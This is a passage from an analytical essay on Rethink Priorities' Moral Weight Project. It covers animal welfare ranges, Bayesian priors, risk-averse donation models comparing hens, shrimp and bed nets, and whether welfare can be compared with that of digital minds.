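Fischer replied that even if the other goods made the human range 100 times larger relative to animals', corporate campaigns for chickens would still look very good in many calculations. Open Philanthropy, a large funder, once estimated that these campaigns did about 10,000 times as much good per dollar as top global health charities if a year of a chicken's life counts as much as a year of a human's. If the chicken's year counts a third as much, and the result is then divided by 100, the campaigns still do about 33 times as much good per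 dollar. However, a hundredfold change would contradict the claim that the choice of theory makes only a modest difference.

### Are intuitions evidence?

Many people find it unbelievable that a chicken could feel a third as much as a person. Nuño Sempere's *A Bayesian Adjustment to Rethink Priorities' Welfare Range Estimates* (2023) treats that reaction as a starting probability and updates it using the project's result.

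Sempere starts with a 40% chance of not caring about chicken suffering at all, and a 60% chance of caring about it between 1/5000 and 1/100 as much as human suffering. He gives the research a 50% chance of having gone wrong. If it went wrong, it could have produced any of 50,000 evenly spaced values. If it went right, its estimate should be within a factor of ten of the truth.

The estimate of 0.332 raises Sempere's average value for a chicken only from 0.00172 to 0.00196 of a human's. It also raises the probability that the research is wrong for Sempere's purposes to 99.5%. Sempere concludes that people with a strong enough prior can ignore the project's results, but warns against taking the numbers literally. The calculation treats welfare ranges as the relative value of animals and ignores the project's wide intervals.

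Sempere's final average depends almost entirely on the starting point. If someone instead spread a 10% probability evenly over the values between 0 and 1, and kept everything else the same, the final average would be roughly 0.1, about fifty times Sempere's. The average before the update would already be half that.

In a comment on Rethink Priorities' estimates, Fischer replied that Sempere's prior is about how much one *cares* about chickens' experiences, not how intense those experiences can be. Sempere largely allows for this in the post, describing the research as wrong about Sempere's own values but possibly right given the project's assumptions.

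Fischer would also distrust intuitions about intensity. Forecasters can improve their intuitions by checking their predictions against what happens, but nobody can check a guess about how intense a chicken's pain is. Fischer cites an experiment by Bratanova and colleagues in which people read about a marsupial from Papua New Guinea. Those who learned that humans hunt it for food judged it less capable of suffering.

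One commenter on Rethink Priorities' post objected that intuitions are the only guide to other animals' minds, and that the team relied on them to choose its proxies. Tim's case also rests on an intuition. Fischer could reply that people know something about pain and friendship from their own lives, but not about being a chicken. That seems right, although few of the people judging Tim's case have been tortured.

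His other answer is that people blame the wrong premise for their discomfort, which comes from adding up welfare across individuals, as it did with the 300 hours of chicken suffering. He doesn't think bees feel almost nothing compared with humans. If he saved a person over several beehives, he says, it might be because many small harms don't always outweigh a large one, or because death is worse for humans.

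I think this is mostly right. But when several premises together lead to an unbelievable conclusion, each of them becomes somewhat less credible, including the welfare ranges. Rethink Priorities says the other assumptions are "just as much to blame", which implies that the estimates are partly to blame too.

### Does everyone's welfare count equally?

Someone can accept that a chicken's pain is a third as intense as a human's and still think that the same amount of pain matters more in a human. Rethink Priorities calls this hierarchicalism. It considers the view very hard to defend and points to critical reviews of the most systematic attempt to do so.

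Fischer gives a more direct reason in the 80,000 Hours interview. Small children have few of the abilities that set adults apart from animals, yet their suffering seems extraordinarily important. A hierarchy based on mental abilities would therefore discount children's pain. One based on species avoids this, but its defenders have to explain why species matters.

Rejecting unitarianism could change the results much more than rejecting hedonism, because nothing like the Tortured Tim thought experiment limits the discount. Rethink Priorities says only that some discount would be reasonable. If a chicken's pain counts for a hundredth as much as equally intense human pain, the moral weight falls from 0.332 to 0.0033. Sempere's 40% chance of not caring about chickens at all is an extreme version of this discount.

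### Symmetry around the neutral point

The project's assumption that welfare ranges are symmetrical around neutral doesn't affect their width, but it does affect the conversion into DALYs.

In the earlier cage-free example, humans ranged from −50 to 50 and chickens from −5 to 5, and the reform recovered 25% of the chickens' negative half, or 0.025 DALYs per hen. If the chickens' range is instead −9 to 1, its width is the same, but the 25% improvement is worth 2.25 points, or 0.045 DALYs. Even a range from −10 to 0 would give only 0.05 DALYs, twice the original figure. This fits Fischer's comment that asymmetry makes at most a twofold difference to Rethink Priorities' estimates.

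That limit depends on the human range staying symmetrical. If humans range from −80 to 20 and chickens from −8 to 2, the reform gains 2 points per hen, but a healthy year of human life is worth only 20 points. The reform then averts 0.1 DALYs, four times the original figure. The limit from Tortured Tim would also be higher. The other goods and bads would only have to be smaller than 80 each, so they could make the human range up to 2.6 times as wide, instead of twice.

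Fischer says the team assumed symmetry because they were unsure, and that settling the question would take empirical research they didn't have time to do. The neutral point is also hard to find. One approach the team was exploring was to take the standards vets use to recommend euthanasia for cats and dogs and apply them to farmed animals.

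## Acting when sentience is uncertain: chickens, shrimp and digital minds

Before the Moral Weight Project, Fischer was comfortable putting the probability that an invertebrate is sentient at about 1%. In the 80,000 Hours interview, he says he now thinks this was far too low and that the range should be more like 10% to 50%, or slightly higher for some species. The project changed his mind about invertebrates, but he had started it already convinced that chickens and pigs matter a lot, and he thought fish probably came reasonably close.

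Studies that use fruit flies as models of human depression strongly influenced him, because researchers cause the symptoms by starving the flies and depriving them of sleep. An animal could still react like a depressed person and feel nothing, so the studies are a reason to go above 1%, but not to choose any particular higher number.

Fischer also concluded that he had discounted invertebrates simply because they are small. He asks Rodriguez to imagine a bee the size of a rhino, with a bee's brain and no sting, and she immediately wants to protect it, though it is no more likely to feel anything than an ordinary bee. He also says he was stunned by how much it moved him when a friend who reared mantises described their last days. By his own standards that is weak evidence, since he distrusts feelings that change after a little contact.

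If nothing else changes, raising the estimated probability that an invertebrate is sentient from 1% to between 10% and 50% makes helping it 10 to 50 times as valuable in expectation.

### Expected value and fanaticism

The expected value of an action is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. In *Prioritizing animals of uncertain sentience* (2023), a post for Rethink Priorities, Clatterbuck compares two hypothetical projects with similar costs. One raises the welfare of 100 million farmed shrimp from −0.01 to 0 each, and the other raises the welfare of 1,000 people from 10 to 50 each. The human project is worth 40,000 units, and the shrimp project is worth 1 million if shrimp are sentient. Even if the chance that they are sentient is only 10%, the shrimp project has the higher expected value, at 100,000.

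The shrimp project wins even though each shrimp gains only a four-thousandth of what each person gains. Farms kill an estimated 300 to 620 billion shrimp a year, compared with about 70 billion chickens, so a shrimp project can reach an enormous number of animals. The result depends on how much each shrimp gains as well as on whether shrimp are sentient. If each shrimp gained 0.004 instead of 0.01, the two projects would tie. Someone could therefore be certain that shrimp feel pain and still choose to help the people, if they thought the pain was faint enough.

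Rodriguez asks whether the real problem is maximising expected value. Fischer agrees that it might be, because following that rule can mean spending money and careers on a tiny chance of something huge. Philosophers call this fanaticism. Duffy's *How can risk aversion affect your cause prioritization?* (2023) gives an example: a 1% chance of saving 1,200 people has an expected value of 12 lives, so it beats a 99% chance of saving 10. A one in 100 billion chance of saving 1.2 trillion people also beats that 99% chance, by the same arithmetic.

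Fischer answers that the charge depends on how low the probabilities are. It has no force for pigs and, on his current view, little for shrimp, since 10% is far higher than one in 100 billion. A rule that rounded tiny probabilities down to zero would not affect the case for shrimp. People who can't accept that case need another objection, and Clatterbuck thinks attitudes to risk offer a better one than the claim that equal suffering counts for less in a shrimp.

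### Three attitudes to risk

People who are averse to the worst case give bad outcomes more weight than their probability alone would justify. Someone who gets to the airport four hours early may agree with Fischer, who arrives 45 minutes before his flight, on the chance of missing the plane and differ only in how much they mind missing it. Shrimp farms cut off the animals' eyestalks to make them mature faster and leave them to suffocate at harvest, so people averse to the worst case fear that shrimp are sentient.

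Other people mainly want to avoid achieving nothing. Fischer connects this attitude with Peter Singer's thought experiment about a child drowning in a pond, which is persuasive partly because the rescuer can definitely save the child. Money spent on shrimp, by contrast, might do no good.

A made-up example shows how much these two attitudes differ. Suppose that pigs have a 0.9 probability of being sentient and that helping them is worth 10 if they are, while shrimp have a 0.3 probability and helping them is worth 100 if they are. The expected value is 9 for helping pigs and 30 for helping shrimp, so helping shrimp is better in expectation.

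A donor who dislikes making no difference could cube the probability that their donation helps. Helping pigs then scores 0.9³ × 10 = 7.3, and helping shrimp scores 0.3³ × 100 = 2.7. A donor who fears the worst case could cube the probability of the good case, that the animals feel nothing. For shrimp, that probability falls from 0.7 to 0.343, which leaves a weight of 0.657 on the bad case, so helping them scores 65.7. For pigs, the weight on the bad case rises from 0.9 to 0.999, so helping them scores 10.0.

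Cubing is a strong form of risk aversion. Someone who did it consistently would turn down a one in five chance of saving 1,000 people in order to save 10 for certain. Clatterbuck squares the probabilities, which is milder, and adds a third project that raises the welfare of a million chickens from −1 to 1, with a 90% chance that chickens are sentient. The table gives each project's gain over doing nothing:

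| | Expected value | Averse to making no difference | Averse to the worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Help 1,000 people | 40,000 | 40,000 | 40,000 |
| Help 100 million shrimp | 100,000 | 10,000 | 190,000 |
| Help 1 million chickens | 1,800,000 | 1,620,000 | 1,820,000 |

Clatterbuck's post lists 810,000 for chickens in the middle column, half of what its formula gives, and uses a slightly different value for doing nothing in the worst-case calculation. Neither error affects the ranking. Chickens rank first every time because they are both numerous and very likely to be sentient. It also helps that each hypothetical chicken gains 200 times as much as each shrimp.

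Clatterbuck reports an objection by Greaves and colleagues that donors who care about making a difference, rather than about how the world turns out, are really concerned with being the cause of something good. Clatterbuck replies that people can have the same attitude toward others' donations. An action might make one of 1,000 possible futures spectacularly better and leave the other 999 unchanged, and a bystander could reasonably prefer an action that improves most of them.

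The attitude can also lead donors back to small animals. A donor who won't bet on shrimp alone might spread money over five kinds of invertebrate, each with a 10% chance of being sentient. If those chances are independent, the chance that at least one kind is sentient is 41%. But if sentience evolved once in a shared ancestor, either all five or none may be sentient, and spreading the money barely helps.

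The remaining attitude in the interview is ambiguity aversion, a dislike of acting on probabilities that are themselves very uncertain. Fischer's probability that pigs matter morally runs from perhaps 0.7 to 0.99, but for shrimp it is "all over the map". An ambiguity-averse donor objects to a chance that could be anywhere from 0.001% to 50%, but not to one known to be 1%. Ambiguity aversion therefore again counts against helping shrimp, though Clatterbuck notes that it could equally be a reason to pay for research into whether they are sentient.

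### What Duffy found

Duffy's report replaces the invented numbers with estimates for real or realistic projects. These projects include bed nets from the Against Malaria Foundation, cage-free campaigns for hens and two projects for farmed shrimp. One stuns shrimp before slaughter, and the other, a hypothetical project, reduces harmful ammonia in their water. Duffy simulated how much good each project would do per $1,000 and then applied several formal models of risk aversion.

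At Duffy's moderate level of aversion to making no difference, a person would give up saving 10 people for certain only if they had at least a 5% chance of saving 1,000 instead. A risk-neutral person would need only a 1% chance. Duffy chose the 5% threshold partly by intuition and partly from a Twitter poll, in which about a third of the risk-averse respondents wanted more than 5%.

Duffy reports the results as powers of ten. Converted into multiples of the good that bed nets do, they are roughly:

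| Attitude to risk | Cage-free campaigns | Less ammonia for shrimp | Stunning shrimp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 60 | 80 | 2 |
| Averse to making no difference | 40 | 8 | 0.4 |
| Averse to ambiguity (higher level) | 40 | 4 | 0.4 |
| Averse to the worst case | 60 | 25 | 1.3 |
| Averse to the worst case and to ambiguity | 40 | 5 | 0.6 |

Hens do well in every row. Fischer says this completely surprised the team, which had also expected attitudes to risk to matter less than they did. The only exception in Duffy's summary is an extreme setting of one model, where the small chance that cage-free campaigns do harm outweighs everything else.

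The table doesn't fully support what Fischer says about shrimp. He tells Rodriguez that shrimp "just dominate" on expected value because there are trillions of them, but a donor needs to know how many animals a dollar reaches and how much it helps them. In Duffy's follow-up report (2023), which covers the same projects, the shrimp ammonia project averts the equivalent of 1,471 DALYs per $1,000, hen campaigns 1,132, shrimp stunning 38 and bed nets 19. The ammonia project therefore leads hen campaigns by 30%, but Duffy had to borrow its costs and chances of success from stunning. Stunning scores far lower because slaughter is brief, while hens spend their lives in cages.

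Fischer also says that aversion to the worst case makes shrimp look even better. That holds in Clatterbuck's model, but in Duffy's model the same aversion moves the ammonia project from slightly better than hens to less than half as good.

Even the 30% lead depends on figures that Rethink Priorities has since replaced. Duffy assumed an average welfare range of 0.44 for shrimp if they are sentient, higher than the 0.29 for hens, because the shrimp estimates had a long upper tail. Adjusted for the probability of sentience, the averages are about 0.18 for shrimp and 0.26 for hens. With the book's means of 0.08 for shrimp and 0.40 for chickens, and everything else unchanged, helping hens would be about two and a half times as good as the ammonia project.

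Fischer says campaigns for hens look good even if a hen has 3% of a human's importance instead of 30%. In the follow-up, Duffy gave hens a welfare range of 0.01 to 0.04 and estimated that the campaigns would still avert 73 DALYs per $1,000, almost four times as many as bed nets. Under similarly sceptical assumptions for shrimp, the ammonia project would only match bed nets, and stunning would avert only 0.5 DALYs per $1,000.

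On the risk-neutral figures, donating to help hens and donating for nets would do equal good if a chicken's sentience-adjusted welfare range were about 0.0044, roughly 1/75 of the 2023 median. Nuño Sempere's sceptical average is lower, at 0.00196, so a donor who shares his starting point should still prefer nets. Fischer describes another such donor, who gives chickens a 4% chance of being conscious and a tiny welfare range even if they are.

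Risk aversion counts most against projects that could backfire. Duffy also modelled attempts to prevent human extinction. A risky attempt with very long-lasting effects had the highest expected value, but it ranked below doing nothing under moderate aversion to making no difference. Fischer mentions the worry that some AI safety projects have sped up AI development.

Rethink Priorities has since said it will keep calculating expected value but will also use risk-averse theories, to find options that look good under all of these approaches.

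### From 90/10 to 60/40

Fischer describes a donor who gives 90% to human causes and 10% to animals. The donor might conclude from the cost-effectiveness figures that all the money should go to chickens. Fischer expects most people to be uncomfortable with that and to move to something like 60/40.

That is a big change in behaviour, but it falls well short of giving everything to hen campaigns, which would do the most good on Duffy's risk-neutral figures. On those figures, $1,000 averts about 130 DALYs if split 90/10 between bed nets and hen campaigns, about 464 if split 60/40, and 1,132 if it all goes to hen campaigns. The 60/40 donor therefore averts less than half the DALYs they could.

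*How should risk and ambiguity affect our charitable giving* argues that risk avoidance and ambiguity aversion can each be a good reason to split donations between charities. Suppose two charities each have an independent 50% chance of doing 100 units of good and otherwise do nothing. A risk-averse donor might weight each unit of good by the square of the probability of achieving at least that much. Giving everything to one charity then scores 25, while giving half to each scores about 31, because the chance of achieving nothing falls from 50% to 25%.

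This works less well for bed nets and hens. Nets are almost certain to work, so moving money to them doesn't insure against a separate risk in the same way. If nets were certain to work and only the hens' sentience were in doubt, the donor following the squaring rule would still put everything into whichever option scored higher, which on Duffy's numbers is the hens. Duffy compared projects one at a time with small sums, and left mixed portfolios and diminishing returns for later work.

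A better reason for a 60/40 split is doubt about the calculation itself. Fischer says he is uncertain at every step, including whether hedonism is true, and that people who are convinced about animals often still give something to the Against Malaria Foundation. A donor can then shift money towards animals because of the calculation without letting it decide the whole budget. But the calculation doesn't determine how much to shift, and nothing in the interview shows why 60/40 is better than 30/70.

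### Digital minds

The episode does not discuss digital minds, but Fischer had written about them a few months earlier with the philosopher Jeff Sebo. In *Intersubstrate Welfare Comparisons* (2023), Fischer and Sebo ask whether anyone could compare the welfare of a biological being with that of an artificial one, such as an AI system running on silicon chips.

They start with a doctor who has to choose between Bob, who has a severed artery, and Jeff, who has a paper cut. The doctor should obviously treat Bob. If the patient with the severed artery is a dog called Rob, it still seems that the doctor should treat him first. Then they imagine Fob, a virtual human with a virtual severed artery "with everything that entails". If there is a real chance that Fob is suffering, the doctor needs some way to compare him with Jeff. Artificial beings might one day outnumber biological ones, so such choices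 could become routine.

Comparisons between animals depend on proxies, which according to Fischer and Sebo are justified only if welfare states have broadly similar structures, functions and origins in different animals. Hens and humans inherited nervous systems from a common ancestor, and pain plausibly serves a similar function in both. An AI system may have none of these similarities. Its designers might give it a state that makes it avoid certain outcomes, but nobody would know how much of that state equals a given amount of human pain. The two might even be different kinds of experience with no common scale.

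The Moral Weight Project's list of traits is hard to apply to digital minds. Numerical ability and transitive inference count as weak evidence about an animal's feelings because of what they suggest about a brain built broadly like ours. A computer program can have both abilities, but hardly anyone would take that as a sign of strong feelings. Fischer has said that the team never intended its models to be used even for nematodes, which are animals.

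Fischer and Sebo still think the comparisons might be possible, for four reasons:

- Sceptics once doubted comparisons between people, and then between species, until researchers found similarities general enough to use. They may find material, structural or functional similarities between brains and AI systems too.
- Rough comparisons are sometimes enough. Someone who can save either an elephant or an ant from a burning house doesn't need precise intensities, and for some policies it is enough to know whether an experience is good or bad.
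- AI systems might be able to describe their experiences, which ants never will. Fischer and Sebo think scepticism about such reports is reasonable for now, but that progress in AI safety and interpretability could earn them some weight.
- Some theories of welfare make the task easier. If welfare consists in satisfying desires, for example, parts of it may be directly observable.

The argument from past success is the weakest of these. Each earlier step relied on some shared biology, which AI systems lack. The successes are also modest, because the animal estimates still depend heavily on the choice of model. Self-reports look more promising, but a system trained on human writing could learn to describe pain fluently whether or not it felt any. The last reason doesn't help anyone who keeps the Moral Weight Project's assumption of hedonism, and Fischer and Sebo themselves think welfare is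 probably a matter of experience.

They argue that the work should start early because research is slow, and that it is worth doing even if it will probably fail, because so many lives could depend on it. This is an expected-value argument, so a donor who hates the risk of achieving nothing could reject it for the same reason they might reject shrimp welfare work.

Clatterbuck suggests extending the work on risk to digital minds, which could be more numerous than shrimp and have even more uncertain probabilities of sentience. Helping shrimp that feel nothing wastes money, but Clatterbuck cites Eric Schwitzgebel's warning that giving moral consideration to AI systems that feel nothing could be catastrophic. Someone who wants to avoid the worst case therefore has a clear reason to help shrimp, but with AI they would risk disaster whether or not they gave it moral consideration.

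In July 2024, Fischer, Clatterbuck and two co-authors announced a Digital Consciousness Project at Rethink Priorities. Knowing the probability that an AI system is conscious would not be enough to determine its welfare range, meaning how good or bad its experiences could be.
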